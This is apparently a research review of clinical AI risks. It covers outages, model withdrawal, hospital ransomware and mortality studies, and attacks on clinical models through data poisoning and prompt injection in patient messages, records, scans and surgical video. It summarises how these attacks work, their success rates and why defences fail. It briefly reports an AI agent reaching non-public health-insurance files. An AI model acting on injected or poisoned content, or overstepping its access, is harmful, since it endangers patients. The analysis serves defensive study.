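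The Microsoft outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 is too recent for studies of this kind. It disrupted email, the messaging service Teams and the AI assistant Copilot for more than 21 hours, according to *Microsoft*, a Greek news report from enikos.gr. Many servers unexpectedly became unavailable, and their traffic overloaded the remaining ones. An Australian lecturer in information technology suggested that faulty health checks, which are meant to protect the service, may have contributed by taking working servers out of use. Microsoft blamed an earlier network upgrade and ruled out a cyberattack, according to Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning after an outage took down Outlook*.

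Reports differ on how the outage affected patients. The National, an Emirati newspaper, reported that hundreds of British hospitals and general practices could not confirm appointments or see patient information, and that Unity Health Toronto had declared a "Code Grey". But *Toronto hospitals and services recover email access after global Microsoft 365 outage* (The Canadian Press, 2026) quotes Unity Health as saying that patient care was unaffected and that people could still telephone. The UK's National Pharmacy Association warned of delays to some prescriptions.

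Losing Copilot may matter more in future. Lowden and Pye (2026) report in *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* that the National Health Service (NHS) in England agreed this year to give Copilot to half a million clinicians and support staff. During the outage, Copilot failed along with email and Teams, which staff would otherwise have used to ask colleagues for help. Northern Ireland buys its computer systems regionally and does not rely mainly on Microsoft, so a similar outage should do less damage there.

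### When the provider withdraws the model

A model can also become unavailable when the network and servers are working. Providers retire old versions, and a clinical service built on one must then move to a newer version that may answer differently. Sometimes the model changes without the clinic knowing. If a vendor's software requests a model by a general name instead of a fixed version, it gets whichever version the provider currently supplies under that name, so a clinic could test a dosing assistant in March and be using a different model in April.

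In June 2026, two leading models became unavailable within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the government was concerned that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

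The suspension lasted almost 19 days, or roughly 450 hours. A service that depended entirely on Fable 5 would have used up ten years of the 44-hour annual allowance. Buying the model through a second cloud company would not have helped, because the suspension also covered Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a vendor could have switched to one of them if it had already tested that model on its own clinical task.

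Anthropic mentioned no health-care customer that lost a service in either of its notices. This is only weak evidence that none did, since such notices rarely list affected customers. But the company had released both models only three days before the order, so few clinics could have come to depend on them. The order would have been much more disruptive if clinics had been using the models for a year.

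The model returned with a new filter that blocked more requests, including some harmless ones about programming, and passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users when this happens. A clinician in a hybrid system could read that notice and treat the answer with more caution, but in an autonomous system the notice may go only to the vendor's software, which has to be programmed to act on it.

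The legal problem could also return. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such export controls can apply when foreign employees use a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools or autonomous agents. A hospital with foreign doctors and nurses might therefore have to restrict who can use its AI, even when the model is working normally.

### Who notices and who takes over

When the connection drops in a hybrid clinic, the clinician sees that the AI's answer is missing and continues without it, probably more slowly. In an autonomous service, the first person to notice may be a patient whose chat has stopped halfway through a description of chest pain. If the AI works in the background, for example by checking blood results and alerting patients to dangerous ones, nobody may notice, because a day without alerts looks the same whether all the results are normal or the system has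 stopped checking them. A separate monitor should test the service every few minutes and call a person if a test fails.

To illustrate the difference in workload with invented figures, suppose two clinics each receive 50 patients an hour. The hybrid clinic has 13 clinicians, who each see four patients an hour with the AI and three without it. The autonomous clinic has two on-call clinicians, who can also each see three patients an hour without the AI. Both clinics then lose the AI for five hours, about as long as a typical outage in the urban emergency department described above.

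| | Hybrid clinic | Autonomous clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who arrive | 250 | 250 |
| Clinicians available | 13 | 2 |
| Patients for each clinician | 19 | 125 |
| Patients seen | 195 | 30 |
| Patients left waiting | 55 | 220 |

The autonomous clinic would need 17 clinicians on standby to see everyone on time, and paying them would cancel much of the saving from autonomy. The hybrid clinic's advantage also costs money, because it employs 13 clinicians every day of the year. Many of the 220 patients in the queue could safely wait until the next day, so the harm depends largely on whether the two clinicians can find the urgent cases. The calculation also assumes that clinicians can still do the work unaided.

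During a silent fault, the hybrid clinic keeps working at full speed on wrong information, and its clinicians help only if they notice the error. A doctor who has just examined a very ill patient, for example, may question a record that shows perfect kidney function. The autonomous clinic has no such check unless its software compares the dates and values in the record or the patient objects.

### Local models and safe defaults

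A hospital can protect itself against some of these failures by running a model on its own computers. This removes the internet link, the cloud host and the model provider from the chain, but adds a local server. If each link works 99.9% of the time, going from five links to three reduces expected downtime from 44 hours a year to 26. The gain will be smaller if the hospital cannot maintain its server as well as a cloud company would.

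Many of the most capable models are not available for local use, and others need more computing power than a hospital has, so the local model is likely to be less accurate than a cloud model. The wide gap between o1-preview and GPT-4 on the management cases described earlier shows that the choice of model can matter a lot. But both of those models run in the cloud, so the gap does not measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by switching to a local model.

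The loss of quality matters much less if the local model is only a backup. Suppose the cloud model gives a good answer 90% of the time and the local model 75%. A hospital that always uses the local model loses 15 good answers in every 100. If it uses the local model only during the 44 hours a year when the cloud model is unavailable, its average for the year is still 89.9%. Users need to know when they are using the weaker model, and the hospital needs to test the switch regularly, because a rarely used backup could be broken for months before anyone notices.

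The backup must also withstand the faults that disable the main system. A model stored on a hospital's own server would have kept working during the Fable 5 suspension, but it would have crashed during the CrowdStrike failure if the server ran Windows and the faulty software.

Some fallbacks need no AI. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its main system for 90 minutes and gave staff two emergency programs, one for looking up records and one for prescribing. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through the prescribing program, and each took about 19 minutes on average to carry out. This was an easy test because the shutdown was planned and began at two in the morning. Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*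 that many hospitals' plans assume at least a read-only copy of the record will survive. They studied a hospital where ransomware made even that copy unavailable, and found that laboratory tests took 62% longer on average.

Where a machine acts directly on the patient, its designers also have to choose a safe default, meaning what it does when it stops receiving information. In closed-loop insulin delivery for people with diabetes, for example, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program, usually on the pump itself, adjusts the insulin. The system can therefore work without the internet, but it cannot adjust the dose safely without the sensor signal. Stopping the insulin could make the patient dangerously ill within hours. Repeating the last dose would be just as bad if that dose was a large one meant to correct high glucose. Instead, the pump returns to a steady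 background rate that a clinician and the patient have set in advance. Without automatic corrections, glucose control gets worse, but the pump still delivers a reasonable amount of insulin while the patient checks glucose by hand.

This works because a reasonable background dose exists and someone can choose it beforehand. An autonomous service that renews prescriptions could similarly extend a familiar blood-pressure drug for a few days, but not a drug that requires a recent blood test. A service that assesses new symptoms has no equivalent, since waiting is usually safe with a sore throat but dangerous with a stroke. If it loses its model, it should at least show a fixed message, stored on the patient's device, that lists the symptoms that need an ambulance and gives a clinician's phone number for everything else.

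## Cyberattacks that shut systems down

In a ransomware attack, criminals break into a hospital's network, disable its computers and demand money to restore them. An accidental outage usually ends once engineers find and repair the fault. After a ransomware attack, some hospitals have worked without their computers for a month, and the best study of the subject found that more of their patients died.

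### How ransomware stops a hospital

*Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper on American hospitals by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, reports that attackers usually get in by tricking an employee or exploiting a known weakness in software the hospital has not updated. In the first case, the employee clicks a link in an email that seems to come from a trusted sender, and the link installs malicious software. Many attackers rent their ransomware from the people who wrote it, so they don't need the skill to write it themselves.

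Attackers use the first computer to look for a way into others. A security consultant told The National that intruders often do this with the operating system's own tools, which makes the intruders hard to notice. Once they control enough machines, they encrypt the files so that only someone with the key can read them. Many also copy the data first and threaten to publish it.

Much of the shutdown after a cyberattack comes from hospitals disconnecting healthy computers to keep the attack from reaching them. At the University of New Mexico's hospitals, technicians detected an intruder at about 11:30 am on 26 October 2026. About 40 minutes later, managers told staff to unplug their computers and turn off the Wi-Fi on their mobile devices, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). The hospitals diverted ambulances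 and cancelled the day's clinics, although it was unclear whether the attackers had encrypted anything.

An AI running in a vendor's data centre would be useless to a hospital in this state, even if the attack did not affect the vendor. The vendor might also cut the connection to protect other customers. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper on radiology and radiotherapy, describes a 2020 attack on a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's imaging network. The hospital lost its connection to the network and had to run its radiology on paper.

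Paper can replace only part of what a hospital loses in a cyberattack. In May 2024, ransomware hit Ascension, a chain of about 140 hospitals. Lisa Watson, an intensive-care nurse who was at work in Kansas, told WBUR's *When ransomware hijacks your health care* (2024) that the electronic charts failed, as did the buttons that summon help for a cardiac arrest. Each unit had a box of paper forms, enough for two to four hours. A doctor told ABC News that during an attack on the University of Vermont's hospitals, the laboratory could not phone urgent results to the wards, so administrators ran paper copies to them.

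In October 2026, a cyberattack hit Community Medical Center, a 24-bed hospital in Falls City, Nebraska. The emergency room stayed open and staff wrote on paper. But the hospital had trouble sending scans to the radiologists who interpret them, so ambulances took critical patients elsewhere, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). A Missouri hospital had diverted critical patients for the same reason in August. The Nebraska hospital would have had the same problem if an AI in the cloud had been reading its scans.

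### Why an attack is worse than an outage

Most of the hospital services that failed in the CrowdStrike outage recovered within six hours, whereas the attack in Vermont caused 28 days of disruption. After an attack, technicians have to find out how the intruder got in, wipe or replace the infected computers, and restore the data from a backup before they switch everything back on. In Falls City, technicians were installing an entirely new network.

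Restored data may also be wrong. Suppose an attacker enters on 1 March and encrypts the records on 20 March. The backup from 19 March is almost complete, but the attacker could have deleted or changed entries in the 18 days before it. The backup from 28 February predates the intrusion but lacks nearly three weeks of prescriptions and test results. With either backup, staff must also type in everything they wrote on paper while the system was down.

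An autonomous system may treat a missing allergy record as evidence that the patient has no allergies, whereas a doctor can ask the patient about the gap. A hospital should therefore not reconnect the system after an attack until someone has checked the data. This may keep the AI unavailable for longer than the record system.

Unlike an accidental failure, an attack can be timed for when few people are at work. Ardent Health Services, which owns the Lovelace hospitals in New Mexico, discovered an attack on Thanksgiving Day in 2023, and Falls City's attackers damaged its network over a weekend. Neither case proves that the attackers planned the timing, and the intrusion at the University of New Mexico came to light late on a Monday morning. An attacker can also find a hospital's backup system and disable it before touching the main one, so the two can easily fail together even if they rarely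 would by accident.

### Patients in hospital when the attack began

McGlave and colleagues compiled a list of 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They linked it to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for Americans over 65. According to the abstract, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, attacked hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

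Comparing deaths before and during the attacks would be misleading, because a hospital that diverts ambulances treats a different mix of patients. The researchers therefore looked at people who were already in hospital when the attack began. They compared them with patients who had been admitted in the previous 35 days and had left before the attack. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have left, so some difference in deaths would exist even without an attack. To remove it, the researchers measured the same difference at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked:

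effect of attack = (still in hospital − already left, attacked hospitals) − (still in hospital − already left, comparison hospitals).

The final version of the study, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), was published in an economics journal, with the mortality figures in its online appendix. The attacks raised the share of these patients who died in hospital by 1.27 percentage points, or about 13 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 21. That is a 34% increase over the sample average of 3.74%. A second comparison, with hospitals that were themselves attacked at least five weeks later, gave an increase of 38%.

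This is good evidence that the attacks caused deaths. A hospital's death rate and patient numbers in one week did not predict an attack in the next, so attackers probably did not happen to strike when patients were already doing badly. The size of the effect is less certain. Without the two largest attacks, the estimate from the first comparison is 1.15 points, and chance becomes a somewhat more plausible explanation. The estimate also covers everything an attack disrupts, including telephones, monitors and laboratory results, so it cannot show how many patients would die from losing an AI alone.

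Harrison and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in deaths after ordinary downtime during surgery at the Mayo Clinic. Both findings could be right, since an hour or two without records during a planned operation is much easier to manage than weeks without most systems.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the week of the 2017 attack. It found no difference in deaths in emergency departments, but it did not count deaths on the wards, where the American study found an increase.

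### The hospital next door

When a hospital diverts ambulances, neighbouring hospitals receive them. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared 19,857 visits to two San Diego emergency departments before, during and after a month-long attack on a nearby health system in 2021.

Daily patient numbers at the two departments rose by 15.1% and ambulance arrivals by 35.2%, HIPAA Journal reports. The number of patients who left before anyone saw them rose by 127.8%. Confirmed strokes more than doubled, but the times from arrival to brain scan and to treatment did not change significantly, so the departments apparently protected their most urgent patients while care for others got worse.

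This was a before-and-after study of a single attack, without a comparison city. Emergency visits may have been rising anyway as the pandemic eased, and the departments stayed busier than before, even after the attack ended. The jump in ambulance arrivals is hard to explain without the diversions, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

The study did not show that the crowding killed anyone. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, cites a more alarming result from Pham and colleagues, who studied people whose hearts stopped outside hospital and who were taken to hospitals near one under attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The lower figure could be one patient out of 22, and in a group that small, chance or unusually severe cases could explain much of the fall.

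Neprash and colleagues found no increase in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals, although those hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients. This reassuring result depends on the neighbours having working systems and spare capacity. The University of New Mexico runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, the kind equipped for the most serious injuries. Associated Press' *A cybersecurity issue forces a major New Mexico hospital to divert patients* (2026) reported that the October attack left the state without one for several hours.

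### The Synnovis death

In June 2024, ransomware disabled the computers of Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several large London hospitals. Health-ISAC, which shares security warnings among health-care providers, attributes the attack to a Russian criminal gang. The hospitals' own computers still worked, but doctors could no longer get most blood tests at normal speed, and hospitals postponed thousands of appointments and operations.

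A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation identified several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

An investigation of one death can trace the steps between an attack and a patient, which a statistical study of thousands cannot, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened without the attack. The patient might have died even with a prompt result, and the trust named the delay as one of several factors. The case does show how an attack on a supplier can contribute to a death in a hospital whose own network is intact. An attack on an AI vendor would reach patients in the same way.

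### How often it happens

Cyberattacks disrupted patient care in the United States at least 65 times between January 2022 and September 2026, according to the Health Management Academy, an American organisation that searched news coverage and hospital statements (Van Alstin, 2026, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*). The National reported the figure as "more than 65". It also mentioned five "power cuts" of over a month, which were probably computer outages.

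The Academy counted 11 attacks in 2022, 21 in 2023, 13 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and eight in the first nine months of 2026, or slightly more than one a month. Hospitals switched to paper in 58 of the 65 cases and diverted ambulances in 26. The true number is higher because the Academy included only attacks whose effects on care became public. It also excluded attacks on vendors, so an American attack like the one on Synnovis would not have been counted.

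Such an attack is rare for any single hospital. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that 163 of 4,531 American hospitals suffered one between 2016 and 2021. That is about 0.6% a year, or one attack per hospital every 170 years, so a hospital can learn little about its risk from its own history.

Three cases from 2026 show how much the disruption can vary.

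| Attacked organisation | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| University of Mississippi Medical Center, February | About three dozen clinics, elective procedures, telephones and email | At least two days, with a warning of more to come |
| Community Medical Center, Falls City, October | Transfer of scans and some appointments | Most of a week, by the hospital's own estimate |
| University of New Mexico, October | Ambulance arrivals, surgery and more than 30 clinics | Hospitals reopened the same day and clinics the next |

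The quick reopening in New Mexico may be partly due to the decision to unplug everything within the hour. But services can reopen before every system works again. In Mississippi, emergency care continued throughout, although staff had trouble accessing electronic records, according to Fox News.

### One supplier, many hospitals

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, handles payments and other paperwork for much of American medicine. After ransomware hit it in February 2024, hospitals across the country had trouble getting paid, although the attackers had not entered their networks. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* describes the company as the main source of more than 100 critical functions and warns that an attack on such a supplier can do more damage than an attack on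 a hospital.

Cyberattacks have also disrupted treatment. Attacks on a company that stored radiotherapy data in the cloud affected more than 40 health systems, according to the white paper on radiology and radiotherapy. For over a week, more than 200 people with cancer could not get treatment at one of them, Yale New Haven Health, which sent patients to nearby hospitals. Its radiotherapy machines presumably still worked, but staff could not use them safely without the data.

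An autonomous clinical service used by many hospitals would be a target of this kind. If 500 hospitals each run their own system, and each has a 0.6% chance of a serious attack in a given year, an average of three lose their system each year. This usually happens at different times, so neighbouring hospitals can take their patients. If all 500 use one vendor with the same annual risk, the average is still three hospitals a year. But in most years none of them lose the service, and about once every 170 years all 500 lose it together, with no neighbours able to take their patients.

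A large vendor can afford better security than a 24-bed hospital, and if this halved the risk, the average would fall to 1.5 hospitals a year. But the vendor would also be a more attractive target, because criminals can demand far more from a company that 500 hospitals depend on. Even if the vendor were safer on average, the worst case would still be an attack that affects all 500 hospitals.

Hybrid clinics could keep working more slowly, as in an accidental outage, unless the attack had also reached the hospitals' own records. Patients of an autonomous service would all have to find a clinician in the same week.

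### Whether AI is making attacks more common

Many security specialists think AI is making attacks easier. Brian Pichman, a college security officer in Illinois, told Shaw Local (*Hospital cyberattacks grow more sophisticated as AI lowers barriers*, 2026) that someone can now build a partly working program in an hour or two. The consultant quoted by The National says AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, can find weaknesses and steal or encrypt data in days instead of weeks. The head of an identity-verification company told Fox News that criminals use AI to clone the voices of doctors and administrators. These claims are plausible, but some of the people making them sell protection against such attacks.

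The counts do not yet show a clear effect on hospitals. Care-disrupting attacks in the Academy's list peaked in 2023, before the most capable models existed. Comparitech, which tracks ransomware, recorded 410 attacks on health-care organisations worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 14% from 360 in the previous six months. But attacks on hospitals, clinics and other providers rose by only 3%, and in the United States they fell by more than 7% (TechTarget, *Healthcare ransomware attacks surge 14% amid growing cyberthreats*, 2026). Attacks on other health-care businesses, such as technology and billing companies, rose by 36% and accounted for about 43 of the 50 additional attacks.

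That shift towards suppliers is worrying for a service that many hospitals share, but six months of data cannot establish a trend, and Comparitech's figures do not show which attackers used AI. The security company SonicWall recorded 264,000 alerts for attacks on British health-care providers in the first five months of 2026, ten times as many as in all of 2025. An alert may be no more than an automated probe that a firewall blocked, so this is weak evidence about successful attacks, but it may be an early sign that attempts have become cheaper.

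AI may have made a difference even though the counts are flat. Hospitals may have become better at stopping attacks while the number of attempts grew, and some attacks from 2026 may not be public yet. TechTarget also cites a Fortified Health Security finding that health-care organisations fixed only 6.4% of identified risks in the first quarter of 2026, down from 23.3% a year earlier. If AI helps attackers find weaknesses faster while hospitals fix fewer of them, successful attacks should eventually increase.

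In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident suggests that attack counts based on criminal gangs may miss part of the risk, because an AI agent can enter a health system without a gang behind it. However, reaching files is very different from shutting down a hospital, and one incident is not enough to estimate how often such intrusions happen.

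## Attacks that change what a clinical AI says or does

An attacker can change a clinical AI's answers while leaving it running. Staff notice ransomware quickly, but nothing about this kind of attack prompts the clinic to use its fallback, so patients keep getting the altered advice until somebody realises it is wrong.

Altering a clinical AI's advice can do more harm than shutting the AI down, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an AI service assesses 1,000 patients a day. If attackers shut it down for ten days and the delays seriously harm two patients a day, the total is 20. If they instead make the AI give dangerous advice to ten patients a day, and five of those are seriously harmed, the total reaches 20 after four days and 300 after two months. An obvious alteration that a nurse spots the same morning would do much less harm than the shutdown. The harm depends mainly on how long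 the altered answers go unnoticed, and an attacker can choose errors that look ordinary.

An attacker can alter the data a model learns from, the records and images it reads, or the instructions it receives. The studies of these attacks are simulations in which researchers plant the false material themselves. They measure how often an attack works once the material is in place, and are little help in estimating how often criminals will try one.

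### False text in the training data

Developers train LLMs largely on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting false material in training data so that the model learns it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2025) simulated such an attack by replacing a small part of The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes, and replacing 0.001% of them, or one in 100,000, was enough to produce harmful models.

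NYU Langone Health, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work, reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm at that level. A statistically significant increase may still be small. The simulation also cannot show how much of the false text a commercial developer's filters would remove.

Poisoning is a common-cause failure because a spare copy of the model on the hospital's own server would contain the same false claim. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that researchers tend to share trained clinical models because training is expensive. One poisoned model could therefore end up in several products. Ordinary tests may miss the problem, since a model trained on false text about a single drug could still pass a general medical exam that has no question about that drug.

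Attackers get a second opportunity when a vendor or hospital fine-tunes a finished model, training it further on its own examples. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines this route and attacks on the model's input, which require no access to the training data.

### Altered messages and records

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker adds text to a model's input to change its output. This works because an LLM receives the clinic's instructions and the patient's data as one text and cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. Tampering with a database can therefore have the same effect as rewriting the instructions, as *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out.

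In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that altered patients' messages before they reached the model. They wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant patient with nausea, and ran each one three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the attack. The models gave unsafe or unsuitable advice in 102 of 108 conversations with the attack (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 without it (3.7%). In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted two turns later, after the simulated patient had asked about safety.

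The researchers also tried a refined attack on three leading models of October 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In 14 of 15 runs, the models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. Without the attack, none of them did. The test used a single scenario with five runs per model, and all three models now have successors, so the result may not hold for current systems.

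*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, October 2026) tested a subtler attack on 591 questions from the American medical licensing exam, each describing a patient. The attack added one passage that argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer, and the study counted how many correct answers changed to that wrong one. It tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, and the older Llama-3.3-70B, each working alone and in a team of AI agents, where several copies of the model discuss the case before they decide.

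| Arrangement | Changed answers, Qwen | Changed answers, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| MDAgents, which uses one agent or a team depending on the difficulty | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| MedAgents, in which specialist agents discuss until they agree | 21.7% | Not reported |

The majority of a team should be able to outvote a member who is wrong if the members make different mistakes, but these agents all read the same false passage. In MDAgents with Llama, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the records without the attack and in almost two thirds with it.

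These success rates are lower than those in Lee and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues adapted some attacks to the patient, whereas Sakib and colleagues' attacker knew nothing about the patient's findings. Success rates vary too much with the model and the attack for a single percentage to describe the risk.

### Altered images and video

In 2019, before LLMs could read images, security researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used AI to add and remove tumours in CT scans. The altered scans fooled both radiologists and software. The newer attacks leave the image of the organ intact and add text that only the AI is likely to act on.

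*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attempts to make four vision-language models, which are LLMs that can also interpret images, ignore cancer. The models received images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. They missed 17% to 41% of the cancers with unaltered input and 57% to 92% under attack. GPT-4o had the largest increase, from 22% to 89%.

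In some images the added text was so faint or small that a person would be unlikely to notice it. Such text worked about as well as conspicuous text on two of the models, but faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. The study is better evidence that the models are vulnerable than of what would happen in a hospital, because it had few patients and tested models that are not ready to read scans alone. Even without an attack, they missed at least one cancer in six.

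Models that interpret surgical video have the same weakness. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of four models on 100 clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a forgotten sponge. Misleading text that stayed on screen throughout the clip cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, from 80% to 50%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Text shown for only part of the clip generally reduced accuracy less.

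The researchers then took ten clips with visible bleeding and added a false statement that there was none. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the bleeding in all ten clips before the attack and 77% of the time afterwards. When the statement resembled ordinary device information, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 93%. The accuracy of o4-mini-high was 50% with both versions of the statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes warned that the text did not match the video, which could alert a surgeon.

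An AI's explanation might not reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. Under attack, the models often got these observations wrong too, so a surgeon who read only the explanation could find a consistent account of an operation without bleeding.

### What a clinician could see

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that clinicians double-check critical decisions, as they would in a hybrid system. Some altered answers are clearly easier to spot than others, but these studies tested models without clinicians, so they did not measure how many a clinician would catch.

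| What the attacker alters | What a clinician might notice | What could easily escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Advice that contradicts a familiar guideline | A false claim about a rarely used drug |
| A note in the record | A plan that does not fit the patient in the room | A false opinion that reads like a colleague's |
| An image or video | Large text on the picture, or an obvious tumour that the AI calls healthy | Faint text beside a tumour that is hard to see |
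| The patient's message or the clinic's instructions | Thalidomide for a pregnant patient | A slightly worse choice between two common drugs |

A clinician is most likely to catch an attack when she examines the patient or image herself. Faint text on a scan may mislead the AI completely but doesn't affect a radiologist's own reading, though she loses this advantage if she reads only the AI's report. A false note can mislead both the AI and the clinician. One of the passages in Sakib and colleagues' study contained the claim that a team of specialists had already agreed on the wrong answer, and a tired junior doctor might well believe it too. Automation bias can also keep a clinician from checking evidence that is in plain view.

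In an autonomous system, a patient might object to absurd advice and a pharmacist might question a strange prescription, but neither is likely to know the whole record. If an attacker made the system prescribe the slightly worse of two common drugs, that prescription would probably reach everyone the attacker targeted.

### Doctronic and the Utah pilot

The best-known test of autonomous prescribing is Doctronic's pilot in Utah, which began in December 2025. State and federal law do not technically allow an AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived those requirements. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

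A patient confirms their identity, chooses a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, and answers questions about side effects and changes in health. The AI checks the earlier prescription and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. The list of about 190 eligible drugs excludes injections, pain management drugs and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

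In the pilot's current first phase, a licensed clinician must authorise every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so the service is still a hybrid system. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, confirms that this rule still applied. Becker's described the pilot in January as working without physician involvement, but that was the plan for a later stage.

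Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That means they initially questioned about 65 of the 720 renewals the AI recommended per 1,000 requests. They usually wanted more information, which a second physician considered unnecessary in most cases. The physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it did not recommend for renewal. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review.

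These figures come from ordinary use and do not measure how the system would perform under attack. In March, outside researchers reported flaws in Doctronic's chatbot, according to MedCity News (2026). The state acknowledges that a third-party security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. In its public update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops prevent controlled drugs from being dispensed without authorisation. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the service refers any close calls to licensed clinicians and checks prescriptions for dangerous interactions.

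The state's answer is reasonable for patients who use the service honestly, but an attacker is not a typical user. The ban on controlled drugs also leaves other dangerous drugs available. Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the list of permitted drugs includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. If an attacker removed the ulcer from the patient's record, the renewal would still be for a permitted drug at an unchanged dose.

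In April, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after launch. The state replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand and that it could change or cancel the pilot. The two sides have since formed a working group. Doctronic said it remained focused on a safe, evidence-based expansion, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing pilot*.

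In the second phase, the company will check only 10% of cases, which is a fairly good way to discover a widespread attack but would protect few of the patients affected. Suppose an attack causes 20 dangerous renewals. A random 10% sample has an 88% chance of including at least one, so a careful reviewer would probably discover the attack. But the sample would contain only two of the 20 on average, and the other 18 patients would get the drug. If the attack affects just five patients, the chance of sampling any of them falls to 41%.

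In October 2026, Utah approved three more such pilots, including one in which the company August AI will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that this pilot ranks drugs by risk and includes third-party evaluation. At first, prescribers will review refills before they are issued, but in later phases they will review them only afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

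### Defences and their limits

Simple defences that try to make the model treat a patient's record only as information, not as instructions, do not work well. When Sakib and colleagues put markers around the record to separate it from the instructions, the attack on Qwen alone succeeded in 30.3% of cases, up from 28.7%. A version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in data still gave the attacker's answer in 48.9% of cases, and its accuracy without an attack fell from 83.2% to 76.5%. The best existing filter reduced the attack's success rate to 14.3% for Qwen and 17.7% for Llama.

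These defences screen mainly for commands. In MDAgents, the best of them stopped both kinds of passage that contained commands. But the note that cited a specialist consensus, which gave a false clinical opinion without any command, still changed 31% of Qwen's answers and 44% of Llama's.

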